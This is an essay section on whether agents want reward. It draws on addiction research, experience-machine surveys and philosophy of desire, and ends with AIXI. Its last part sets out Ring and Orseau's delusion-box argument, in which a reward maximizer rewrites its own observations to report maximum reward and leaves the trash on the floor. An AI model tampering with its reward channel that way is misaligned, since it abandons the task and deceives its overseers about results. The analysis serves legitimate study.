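
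### What happens to people who try drugs

Byrnes's account suggests that a first dose might rewrite a person's values, which raises the question of how often the new desire takes over. The best-known figures come from Anthony, Warner and Kessler's 1994 analysis of a survey of about 8,000 Americans aged 15 to 54, conducted in the early 1990s. They counted someone as dependent if the person had ever met the psychiatric criteria, which include trying and failing to cut down.

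| Drug | Share who had tried it | Share of those who ever became dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 76% | 32% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23% |
| Cocaine | 16% | 17% |
| Alcohol | 92% | 15% |

In a household survey, about three quarters of the people who had tried heroin had never become dependent on it. The survey probably understates the risk, because it missed people in prison, people without homes and people who had already died of an overdose. People who try heroin also differ from people who refuse it, so the refusers might have a higher or lower risk of dependence. Even so, the figures are evidence against the idea that one dose usually makes a person want only the drug.

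The tobacco row is the most surprising, because few people would describe a cigarette as ecstasy, yet a larger share of smokers than of heroin users had become dependent. How good a drug feels is evidently a poor guide to how often users become dependent, which fits the evidence that wanting and liking can separate. Cigarettes are also cheap and legal, so people have many more chances to repeat the experience. For cocaine, Wagner and Anthony estimated in 2002 that about 5% of users become dependent in the first year and about 15% within ten years, so much of the dependence develops with repeated use.

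Byrnes's account is consistent with these numbers. A dose may raise the score of taking the drug again but leave it below the scores of a job, a marriage or a good night's sleep. The drive to take the drug would then grow stronger, but the person would still usually choose something else. However, the account predicts only that the score goes up, not whether 5% or 95% of users will become dependent.

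The figures also make it harder to explain refusal as a sound calculation about reward. In the example above, the patient reward maximizer assumed that addiction was certain. If the chance is one in four, the expected loss falls from 190 to 47.5, and the dose becomes worth taking. These numbers are invented, and different ones could easily reverse the result. Someone who refuses for the sake of friends and work should also become more willing to take heroin as the risk falls, so we couldn't distinguish the two motives by telling people the true odds.

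### A drug with no drawbacks

Suppose chemists made a drug that felt as good as heroin, cost nothing, carried no stigma and left no craving. Many people would probably take it on a free evening. That would show that they value pleasure, which hardly anyone denies. To find out whether they value anything else, we would have to offer the drug *in place of* something they care about, and make sure that choosing it didn't reduce their total pleasure.

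The commenter who argued with Byrnes about cocaine suggested an offer of this kind. A mathematician could take a drug that creates the feeling of having solved a famous problem, and would probably refuse. Byrnes pointed out that no one is born with a reward for solving that problem. The built-in rewards are more like satisfying one's curiosity and winning the admiration of people who matter, and the mathematician expects the solution to bring both. Byrnes then considered several variations:

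- If a pill promised real insight and real admiration, though not for this problem, the mathematician would expect to solve some other important problem and would gladly take it.
- If it only planted a false memory of success, the mathematician would refuse.
- If it produced the good feeling with no insight or admiration behind it, the mathematician would decline it for the same reason that people decline cocaine.
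- If someone secretly revealed the solution and let the mathematician take full credit, at least some people would agree.

These guesses sound plausible. They suggest that the mathematician isn't especially attached to the problem, and is more attached to insight and admiration than to a bare feeling. Byrnes thinks that people turn down the stolen credit because their social instincts respond to what a person is thinking, which makes undeserved admiration unappealing even to imagine.

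The same commenter gave an example in which later feelings can't matter. One button makes a rabbit disappear painlessly, and another makes it disappear painfully. Either way, the person then takes a pill and forgets everything. Most of us would press the painless button, though we would feel the same afterward. The painless choice probably does feel better at the moment of choosing, but that feeling is part of how we make the choice, and what we choose is still that the rabbit should not suffer.

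### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a more general version of the harmless drug in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a machine that could give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but you wouldn't know you were there. You could believe that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your experiences for the next two. Other people could use the machine too, so no one would need you to stay outside to look after them.

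Nozick thought we would refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine would confine us to a reality that people made.

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser uses a harsher version to argue that pleasure is not the only human motive. Scientists offer you a machine that will give you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life. They will launch you and the machine into deep space at nearly the speed of light, so that nobody can interfere. This removes the fear that someone will switch the machine off, as well as the withdrawal and poverty that give people other reasons to refuse heroin. Muehlhauser reports that most people still decline, because they also want to visit Costa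 Rica and help the people they love, but he gives no survey figures.

Some of Muehlhauser's readers were less sure. One suspected that the word "machine" makes people think of something like a morphine pump, and that they might answer differently if offered a rich simulated world. Another would mind being alone in such a world, even knowing that they wouldn't feel alone inside it. This reader would give up a little fun to share a world with others, but would probably choose the best possible solitary simulation over an ordinary life.

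### What the surveys found

Philosophers have since put versions of Nozick's question to ordinary people. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers asked people whether they would enter the machine, and 84% said no. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven got a similar result. They also asked other people about a pill that would give them the same kind of pleasant experiences.

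Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario, a stranger at your door tells you that your whole life so far has been a simulation. Scientists plugged you into an experience machine by mistake, and you can now stay or leave. De Brigard told some people nothing about their real lives, and told others that they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail or rich artists in Monaco.

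| Survey | Choice | Share who chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter the machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill with similar effects | 53% |
| De Brigard | Stay in; real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in; really a rich artist | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in; really a prisoner | 87% |

About half of people would stay in Nozick's machine if they learned that they were already inside one. If people refused to enter because they cared above all about living in the real world, we would expect most to leave. De Brigard attributes the result to *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer what one already has, whether that is life inside the machine or outside it.

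This weakens Nozick's argument, but it doesn't support the view that people want only pleasure. Half of those who could have a real and pleasant-sounding life as a rich artist in Monaco would turn it down. They may have doubted that money would make them happier, or they may have been attached to the friends, family and life they knew, whether or not it was simulated. On Byrnes's account, we would expect this attachment, because the people and places in someone's past are the ones that have had a chance to acquire value. Calling the attachment a "bias" assumes that keeping a familiar life isn't itself one of the things people want.

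More people would take the pill (53%) than enter the machine (29%), though both offer pleasant experiences that are out of touch with reality. This may be because a pill is more familiar and less drastic than a tank. Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that would improve how well people functioned, and far more would take that one. So people don't object to changing their brains as such, and many are happy to do so when it helps them do things in the real world.

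Weijers tried to remove the preference for the familiar by asking about a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. The stranger now has to spend the rest of his life in one or the other. Weijers asked people to judge which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on the stranger's family and assuming that the machine worked perfectly. They split almost evenly, which makes the original 84% look like a poor measure of how many people value reality over pleasure. But judging what is best *for* a stranger isn't the same as saying what one wants, since a parent may want things for a child that don't benefit the parent.

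One of Muehlhauser's commenters doubts that such answers are worth anything. The commenter argues that people like to think of themselves as strong-willed, but many can't resist the online game *World of Warcraft*, and if the experience machine were real and easy to obtain, the streets would be empty. The commenter may well be right about what people would do after trying the machine. The argument is less persuasive about what they want beforehand, because a person who enters for an hour and never leaves may have been changed by that hour. Still, the surveys should be taken with caution, because it is easy to give a noble answer to a questionnaire and many people spend their evenings in virtual worlds.

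### Pleasure is not quite the reward signal

The experience machine offers pleasure, but the previous section gave reasons to think that "reward" in the brain might mean other things too. Muehlhauser uses the same research to argue that we want more than pleasure. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as anyone. Treatments that block or deplete dopamine reduce people's desire for amphetamine and cocaine, but not the pleasure of taking them. Muehlhauser suggests that pleasure and wanting are easy to confuse partly because some of the same neurons carry signals for both.

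This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Muehlhauser draws. It shows that something other than pleasure can drive people to act, but not that they act for the sake of their friends or a trip to Costa Rica. A commenter makes the related objection that people who refuse the machine may also want a "dopamine hit," in which case a proper offer would have to stimulate wanting and learning as well as liking. It isn't clear that this would make the offer more tempting. Such a machine would make me want things intensely once I was inside, but from the outside that sounds like a reason to stay away. If the reward signal is whatever drives wanting or learning, hardly anyone seems to seek it as such.

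### Turner's pizza

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, is probably the best-known critic of the idea that trained agents want reward. But Turner thinks that most people about to eat a pizza would choose the pleasure of eating it without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry and needed the calories. This is an important concession, because people who simply aimed at futures in which they had eaten pizza would choose the pizza.

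This is a separating choice for pleasure, and Turner guesses that pleasure wins. Turner concludes that people are weakly motivated by how their experiences feel, but doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward prediction error. The pizza example damages the heroin argument more than "weakly" suggests, because people do many everyday things largely for the experience, such as watching comedies, taking hot baths and listening to jazz. They would be foolish to keep doing these things if the experience stopped.

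But the answer depends on what the person wants. Many mothers would rather have their son recover from an illness without their ever knowing than believe he had recovered while he got worse, and they would be appalled by the second option. In the terms used earlier for the trash robot, the weight on the signal is large compared with the weight on a pizza but small compared with the weight on a child.

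Turner's account of learning suggests why people might differ in this respect. When someone eats pizza with friends, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see them" or "the pizza place is nearby." If they went thinking "this is going to feel so good," the reward would strengthen that thought instead, and they would become a little more likely to choose things for how they feel. If this is right, how much people care about reward depends partly on what they were thinking when earlier rewards arrived.

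## Addicts who want to stop

Addicts who want to stop are a hard test for the claim that an agent's goal is whatever utility function describes its choices. Suppose a man who smokes two packs a day tells his doctor that he wants to quit, then buys another pack on the way home. A utility function fitted to his purchases ranks smoking above quitting, which contradicts what he told his doctor. People who refuse heroin are an easier case because their choices match what they say they want.

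### Frankfurt's addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he always ends up taking it. But he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this desire about his desires a *second-order volition*. Because of it, the addict can say, without contradicting himself, that he takes the drug against his will.

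Frankfurt's willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university teaching page, he would do whatever it took to get the craving back if he lost it. Frankfurt also imagines a *wanton*, who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

All three addicts ordinarily take the drug, so a utility function fitted to their drug-taking would be the same for each. If someone offered them a free cure, the unwilling addict would accept it, the willing addict would refuse it, and the wanton would follow whichever desire was stronger at the time. Choices can therefore still be evidence of goals in Frankfurt's cases, but an observer has to look at the choices people make about their own future desires as well as the choices those desires produce.

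Frankfurt sides with the second-order volition and treats the craving as an outside force. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is just one more desire, and may have no special claim to be the person's own. If a woman raised in a strict sect wishes she didn't love dancing, few of us would conclude that she doesn't really want to dance.

Frankfurt also stipulates that the addict always gives in to the craving. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, notes that neither addict controls what he does, but that they differ in whether taking the drug expresses who they are. Whether real addicts lack control to this degree is an empirical question.

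### Parfit's injection

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug whose injections are neither pleasant nor painful. Someone offers you an injection. If you accept, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire isn't pleasant or painful in itself either, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

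Most people would decline. Parfit used the case against one kind of *desire-fulfilment theory*. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) defines the general theory as the view that what is best for someone is what would best fulfil their desires throughout life. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) gives an exact version that counts only *basic* desires, which correspond to terminal goals. It adds the intensities of the basic desires that the person satisfies and subtracts the intensities of those that go unsatisfied.

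Say that the morning desire has an intensity of 10, and that your standing wish not to be an addict has an intensity of 2 each day. Over 40 years, or 14,600 mornings, the injections add 146,000 and the frustrated wish subtracts 29,200. By this sum, becoming an addict has improved your life by 116,800, which is hard to believe. Heathwood leaves Parfit's case aside but defends a similar conclusion about desires that advertising creates. He argues that if you still want a gadget once you have it, having it is good for you, however the desire came about.

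Parfit's argument is about what is good for people and is compatible with several views of what they want, but it also bears on terminal goals. In the morning, you don't want the injection as a means to pleasure, and the desire arrives an hour before there is any pain to avoid. The injection is therefore a terminal goal, even though you would rather not have had that goal. So a goal can be terminal whether or not the agent approves of having it.

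### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy model an addict as choosing the plan with the highest total utility over time, discounting later utility. On this account, the smoker's purchases always match the smoker's preferences. Past use builds up a stock that fades slowly, much as fitness does. A larger stock makes life worse overall but makes the next dose more valuable. According to Redish's summary in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), a user becomes addicted when this feedback outweighs the drug's bad consequences.

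Staying addicted can then be the best available choice. Suppose quitting costs 30 in misery this week and makes every later week better by 2. With a weekly discount rate γ, quitting is worth

−30 + 2(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = −30 + 2γ/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 this is −30 + 18 = −12, so the addict carries on. With γ at 0.95 it is −30 + 38 = 8, so the addict quits. (These numbers are invented.)

When someone with γ at 0.9 says "I want to stop", they could mean "I wish I had already stopped", which is true, because a life without the stock is better by 2 a week. People also truthfully say they would love to speak Russian but never open the textbook. This fairly describes some smokers. On Becker and Murphy's account, the drug need not be a terminal goal either, since the addict has one fixed utility function and the drug is one of many things that enter it.

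The theory was right that addicts respond to prices, but it makes their plans too consistent. Someone who discounts exponentially, by the same factor for each week of delay, never has a reason to restrict their own later choices, because they expect to agree with them. Yet people throw their cigarettes away, and some drinkers take disulfiram in the morning so that drinking in the evening will make them sick. The woman with the thalamic electrode begged others to limit her access to the stimulator.

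Redish reports that people and animals discount *hyperbolically*, so a reward R delayed by d is worth R/(1 + kd). This allows preferences to reverse. For example, k could be 1 per day, with a cigarette worth 10 and a health benefit worth 16 that arrives three days after the smoker turns the cigarette down.

| When the smoker chooses | Cigarette | Health | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days ahead | 10/11 = 0.91 | 16/14 = 1.14 | Don't smoke |
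| With the cigarette in hand | 10/1 = 10 | 16/4 = 4 | Smoke |

The smoker sincerely prefers to smoke now but not next week. The smoker's terminal goal hasn't changed, because the cigarette and health each have the same value as before, but the cigarette gets more weight when it is immediate. A single utility function fitted to both choices would have to include the time of choosing, so what the smoker wants would depend on the day.

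### Wanting that outgrows liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that drugs can change the brain so as to increase "wanting" without increasing "liking". Their *incentive-sensitization theory* combines three findings:

- Repeated drug use, especially in bursts with breaks between them, makes the dopamine system of some individuals more reactive.
- The change lasts for months or years after the drug use stops.
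- Dopamine produces "wanting", not pleasure.

If all three are true, a vulnerable person will feel a stronger and stronger pull toward the drug, even if they enjoy it no more than before. The pull comes in spurts, when the person sees a reminder of the drug or vividly imagines taking it. It can return long after withdrawal has ended, which would explain why people relapse months after leaving a clinic.

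*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. Some of the best evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of those on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Others crave their own medication and visit several neurologists to get more, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

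"Wanting" can even attach to something painful. Rats normally touch an electrified rod once or twice and then avoid it. When experimenters stimulated part of the amygdala each time a rat came near the rod, the rats kept returning to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. This resembles Parfit's injection more closely than one might expect of a real case.

Robinson and Berridge also describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge take this as "wanting" without any conscious desire. It could also be plain reinforcement, in which an unfelt burst of dopamine strengthened the movement that came just before it. Either way, the result is awkward for anyone who infers goals from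 choices. A utility function fitted to the presses would assign cocaine a higher value than salt water. But the users didn't believe that the button gave them cocaine, so they can't have been pressing it in order to get cocaine.

Some researchers doubt that the theory extends to opioids. Much of the early work used stimulants, and these researchers deny that heroin raises dopamine or that opioid addiction depends on it. Robinson and Berridge reply that opioids release dopamine indirectly, by inhibiting cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons, and that reminders of heroin activate the same circuits in users. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, a review from January 2026, examines the question at length. Robinson and Berridge also concede that many people take drugs for ordinary reasons, such as fitting in or relieving distress,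 and may never become sensitized.

### Redish's model

A. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, offered a more mechanical explanation in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). It starts from the prediction error described earlier. With food, the error shrinks to zero as the animal learns what to expect, but cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expected the drug. Redish asked what would happen to a learner whose error could never reach zero.

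Leaving out delays and later states, the model's error for a drug is

δ = the larger of (R − V + D) and D

where R is the drug's ordinary reward, V is the value the learner has assigned to taking it, and D is the extra dopamine. After each dose, V rises by a fraction of δ. Take R as 10, D as 1 and the fraction as one half, and compare the drug with juice that has the same R and no D.

| Times received | Juice: error | Juice: new value | Drug: error | Drug: new value |
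|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 2.75 | 9.63 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 1.38 | 10.31 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 1 | 10.81 |
| 100 | about 0 | 10 | 1 | 58.31 |

For the first few doses, the drug's value is only slightly higher than the juice's. From the fifth dose on, the error stays at 1 and the drug's value rises by 0.5 with each dose, without limit. In Redish's model, the learner picks options in proportion to their values, so it chooses the drug over the juice about 52% of the time after four tries of each and about 85% after a hundred.

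The drug's value keeps growing only because of the rule that the error can't fall below D. Without that rule, the value would settle at 11, where R − V + D is zero, and the drug would be a reward 10% bigger than juice. So the model's main assumption is that nothing the animal learns can cancel the drug's dopamine.

Redish used an R of 1 and a D of only 0.025 in the published simulations, and still found that more experienced learners chose the drug more often. The learners also cut back less on the drug than on natural rewards when costs rose. Rational addiction, according to Redish, instead predicts a similar response to cost for both. Redish thought it highly unlikely that value grows forever, and also tried a version in which each dose weakens the effect of dopamine by 1%. In the example above, the extra dopamine could then add no more than 50 in total (0.5 × 1/(1 − 0.99)), but the learner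 would still greatly overvalue the drug.

After a hundred doses, this learner would usually turn down juice worth 40 for a drug that delivers 10, so it isn't after the most reward. This is true even if D counts as reward because it also trains the learner, since 10 + 1 is still far less than 40. The value it has learned for the drug no longer estimates anything it will receive. If people's brains work at all like this, an addict's choices don't maximize reward on any ordinary count, and the slogan that "agents want reward" is wrong about addicts, the people it seems to fit best.

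### Testing the model on blocking

The model predicts that *blocking* should not occur with drugs. In blocking, a rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that is later presented with the tone. The rat already expects the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. For the same reason, the child in Byrnes's candy example learns no desire for brain signals. With a drug, there should always be an error, so the rat should learn about the light as well, and an addict would keep acquiring new reminders of the drug indefinitely.

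Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking, contrary to the prediction. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, tried again with nicotine, which, unlike cocaine, makes dopamine neurons fire in bursts. They gave some of their 134 male rats food and others nicotine infusions. For ten days, one group of rats in each condition received the reward together with a first cue, while for another group that cue was unrelated to the reward. For the next four days, every rat received the reward with a second cue. Jaffe and colleagues then measured how much the rats pressed a lever that only turned on the second cue. A score of 0.5 means that they pressed it no more than a lever that did nothing.

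| Reward | Second cue, no earlier predictor | Second cue, after a cue that already predicted the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine. But neither nicotine score differed reliably from 0.5, so the nicotine rats may have learned nothing about the second cue in either condition, which would leave no learning for blocking to prevent.

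Jaffe and colleagues therefore looked at the quarter of the rats that had responded most strongly to the first cue. Among those trained with food, the score fell reliably, from 0.92 for the first cue to 0.66 for the second. Among those trained with nicotine, it fell from 0.91 to 0.74, which wasn't statistically reliable. The nicotine group had only seven rats, so a real fall of 0.17 could easily miss the threshold. Redish describes the result as "exactly as predicted by the Redish model", but seven rats are too few to support that claim.

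Another test contradicted the model. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then took one lever away and reduced the dose on the other. If the model were right, the remaining lever would have kept gaining value with every dose. Redish acknowledges that it didn't, and suggests that the model may describe only the minority of animals that become addicted. That is possible, since only some people who try a drug become dependent on it, but limiting the model in this way makes it harder to refute.

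Another objection, from *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioral addiction, is that the model attributes addiction to a special effect of drugs, although people become addicted to gambling without taking any. Redish and colleagues had already proposed a separate explanation for gambling, in which gamblers learn from their wins but treat their losses as belonging to a different kind of situation. Given these problems, the 2004 model proves that a learner *could* come to prefer what rewards it less, but there is only weak evidence that addicts are such learners.

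### What happens when addicts have something else to choose

If a drug's value really swamped everything else, offering an alternative would make little difference. In many experiments it makes a great deal.

One way to measure how much a rat values cocaine is to keep doubling the number of lever presses needed for each dose until the rat gives up. Some rats go on to about a thousand presses, and by this measure they value cocaine above the calorie-free sweetener saccharin. In an experiment published in 2007, Lenoir and colleagues in Serge Ahmed's laboratory in Bordeaux instead let rats choose eight times a day between a lever for intravenous cocaine and a lever for sweetened water, and 94% preferred the water. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating use reversed this preference. Redish suggests that the doubling test engages habit while the choice engages planning, and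 that the two systems value cocaine differently. If so, no single number describes how much a rat wants cocaine. Another laboratory found a subset of rats that chose cocaine, and these rats also valued it more in other tests, such as crossing an electrified floor to get it.

Company can also draw animals away from a drug. In 2018 Venniro and colleagues, at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin and then let them choose between the drug and a minute with another rat. The rats chose the other rat nearly every time, including those that scored high on a measure of addiction. They chose the drug more often when the researchers delayed access to the other rat or punished the social choice with shocks. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* describes a milder experiment on mice, with consistent results. Four 15-minute sessions with a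 companion undid a learned preference for the place where the mice had received cocaine, though four new cocaine sessions brought it back.

With people, the alternative to the drug can be money. Higgins and colleagues (1994) randomly assigned 40 adults dependent on cocaine to counseling with or without vouchers for retail goods. The first clean urine sample earned $2.50, each consecutive clean sample earned $1.25 more than the one before, and a positive sample reset the amount. A patient whose samples were all clean could earn nearly $1,000 in 12 weeks. The voucher group stayed continuously off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others, and 75% of them completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40%.

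Surprisingly, such small sums could compete with cocaine, which had cost some of these people far more than $1,000. The vouchers came quickly and reliably, while getting back a job or a marriage is slow and uncertain, and this difference matters a lot to someone who discounts hyperbolically. But many patients still used cocaine. Redish attributes this to the growth in the drug's value and predicts that vouchers will work best early in an addiction.

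The largest natural experiment is the Vietnam War. Heroin was cheap and very pure there, and about one in five US Army enlisted men became addicted to narcotics. Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, drew a random sample of about 470 men who came home in September 1971, along with about 495 others whose urine had tested positive for drugs as they left. Her team interviewed most of them 8 to 12 months later, and some again after three years. Of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam, only 5% became addicted again within ten months and 12% within three years, counting even brief relapses. About half of them used heroin at least once after coming home, so roughly three quarters of those who used it did not become addicted again.

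These men left behind a war, easy access to heroin, and the rooms and friends they associated with it. The Army also tested them and kept back those who failed until they were clean. Their recovery doesn't show that a heroin addict in Chicago could stop as easily by deciding to. It also isn't good evidence against incentive sensitization. Robinson and Berridge stress that a sensitized reaction often appears only where the person has taken the drug, and give the example of flight attendants who smoke but seldom crave a cigarette until the plane is about to land. But the veterans' recovery does refute the idea that heroin addiction permanently replaces what a person wants.

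### Compulsion or choice

The usual argument for compulsion goes back to Socrates, who held that nobody willingly goes toward what they think is bad. As Heyman (2017) sets it out, addicts relapse even though they know the drug does them more harm than good, so their drug use must be compulsive rather than willing. This argument fails for the hyperbolic smoker, who thinks smoking is the better option while holding the cigarette and changes their mind again afterward.

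On the choice account, which Heyman defends, addicts take drugs for reasons. *Alternative Models of Addiction* (Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, 2015) describes addictive behavior as a means to ends the person desires, but notes how much the choice account's defenders disagree about whether those ends are rational. If that is right, the drug is an instrumental goal. A man who drinks to get through lonely evenings should drink less once he has company, much as someone who learned that penicillin was harmful would stop wanting to inject it. On similar grounds, *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) criticizes models like Redish's for treating addiction as a compulsion caused by prediction errors.

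The vouchers and the veterans count heavily against compulsion in the strict sense, in which nothing the person cares about affects what they do. Robinson and Berridge agree, and propose a weaker sense, *motivational compulsion*, which "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it", as severe hunger does. People can resist it many times and still eventually give in. Suppose a recovering addict has ten urges a day and resists 99% of them, which would look like excellent self-control to someone who saw only one urge. The chance of getting through 30 days without giving in is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

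This seems to me the most plausible account of people who sincerely want to stop and fail, but it gives up much of what "compulsion" usually means, because the person still chooses each dose. Robinson and Berridge and the choice theorists may disagree less about what happens in an addict's head than about whether such a lopsided contest should be called a choice.

### Two goals, a new goal or a faulty drive

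Suppose an addict spends his evenings taking a drug instead of being with his family, and a utility function fitted to those choices assigns 8 to an evening with the drug and 5 to an evening with his family. Someone then offers him a free pill that will painlessly and permanently end his desire for the drug. According to the fitted function, he should refuse, because he would be exchanging a long series of 8s for a long series of 5s. If he gladly takes the pill, he isn't deciding by those numbers.

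Withdrawal complicates this. If he takes the drug only to avoid feeling ill, the drug is only a means, and a pill that removes the illness would leave him no reason to take the drug. His taking the pill would then be no evidence of a conflict between goals. The more relevant cases are people who relapse long after withdrawal has passed and who would still take the pill.

An addict who wants to stop would take a pill to be rid of his craving, which is a reason to call the craving a drive rather than a goal. One could say that he has two terminal goals, the drug and his family, whose weights shift with what is in front of him, as everyone's do to some extent. For example, a father who is too tired to play with his son on Tuesday cares more on Saturday, but he wouldn't take a pill to stop caring.

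Wanting to be rid of a desire isn't enough to make the desire faulty. A woman who wishes she didn't love dancing might take a pill to stop loving it, just as an addict might take one to stop craving a drug, but it would be odd to call her love of dancing faulty. Redish's model and incentive sensitization each describe a fault in the addict's desire that the dancer's need not have. In Redish's model, the learner's value for the drug is wrong by the learner's own standard, because it exceeds anything the drug delivers. In sensitization, "wanting" grows while the pleasure stays the same. The dancer may enjoy dancing exactly as much as she is drawn to it. So "faulty drive" is a factual claim about how a desire relates to its payoff, and it could be true of one addict and false of another with the same habits.

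The willing addict is the best candidate for someone whose terminal goal has changed. He would refuse the pill, and if the desire faded he would try to restore it, as most people would if they felt their love for their children fading. The goal would now be his own, even though someone who knew him before his first dose might call it a bad goal that the drug had given him. It is hard to know how many real addicts are like this, because those who are content with their addiction have little reason to talk to a doctor or researcher about stopping.

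## An ideal reward maximizer that can alter what it observes

AIXI is a hypothetical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. We can't directly observe an addict's terminal goal, but we know AIXI's because Hutter defined it to maximize reward. We can therefore work out what an agent with that goal would do if it could get the reward signal without the thing the signal normally indicates.

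### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, together with a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives the full formula. Leaving out discounting, AIXI picks the action *a* that makes this sum largest:

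Σ w(q) × R(q, a)

Here q is a possible world, w(q) is the weight AIXI gives that world, and R(q, a) is the total reward it expects there if it takes action *a* and then follows its best plan. The starting weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that simulates the world, so simpler worlds start with more weight. AIXI discards any program that predicts an observation incorrectly.

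Suppose AIXI controls the trash robot and only two possible worlds remain. The program for one is two bits shorter, so that world gets a weight of 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. Turning left would earn 5 in the more likely world and nothing in the other. Turning right would earn 3 in the more likely world and 10 in the other. The expected reward is 0.8 × 5 = 4 for turning left and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 for turning right, so the robot turns right.

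The same sum determines when AIXI explores. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it looks for information only when it expects that information to be useful, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough about its world. No other agent can expect more reward on average across all these worlds, weighted this way, though another might do better in a particular world. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but programmers have built approximations that play simple games.

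*AIXIjs* (2017) is a web browser demonstration of such agents. Each agent has a utility function in its code. For a reward-seeking agent, that function just extracts the reward from what the agent has received, and replacing the function turns the agent into one that seeks information. These agents also have no habits, because they never meet the same history twice. They can't store a value for it, so they have to plan again at every step.

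### The delusion box

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. Ring and Orseau worked out a similar idea more formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the world into an *inner environment*, which contains what the designers care about, such as the building and its floors, and a *delusion box*, which every observation passes through on its way to the agent. At each step, the agent acts on the inner environment and also gives the box a program, which can change the next observation in any way. At first the box changes nothing, and the agent has to discover it by exploring.

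The reward is part of the observation, so a reward maximizer can program the box to report a reward of 1, the highest possible, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being there, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it ignores a box that exists. Ring and Orseau make the comparison as unfavorable to the box as they can. They suppose that trying to use a box that doesn't exist earns nothing, and that behaving normally in a world without one earns 1 every time. The average reward is then at least P with the box and at most 1 − P(1 − r̄) without it, so the agent will use the box once

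P > 1/(2 − r̄)

Say that the trash robot averages 0.6 by clearing floors, which puts the threshold at about 0.71. Over 100 steps, it compares these totals:

| Probability that the box exists | Total reward if it uses the box (at least) | Total reward if it doesn't (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 72 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 68 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 |

Once the robot is sure about the box, it leaves the trash on the floor. A robot with an easier job might keep cleaning for longer. If its average reward were 0.99, it might not stop until it was 99% sure. High rewards for cleaning can therefore delay the point at which the robot stops, but they keep it cleaning indefinitely only if cleaning always earns the maximum reward.

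The robot can prefer the box's reward without having experienced it. Olds's rats sought the current only after a first shock, and Byrnes can read about cocaine without being drawn to it, but AIXI only needs to predict a higher total reward. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard notes that the argument applies to reward maximizers of this kind in general, not just AIXI.

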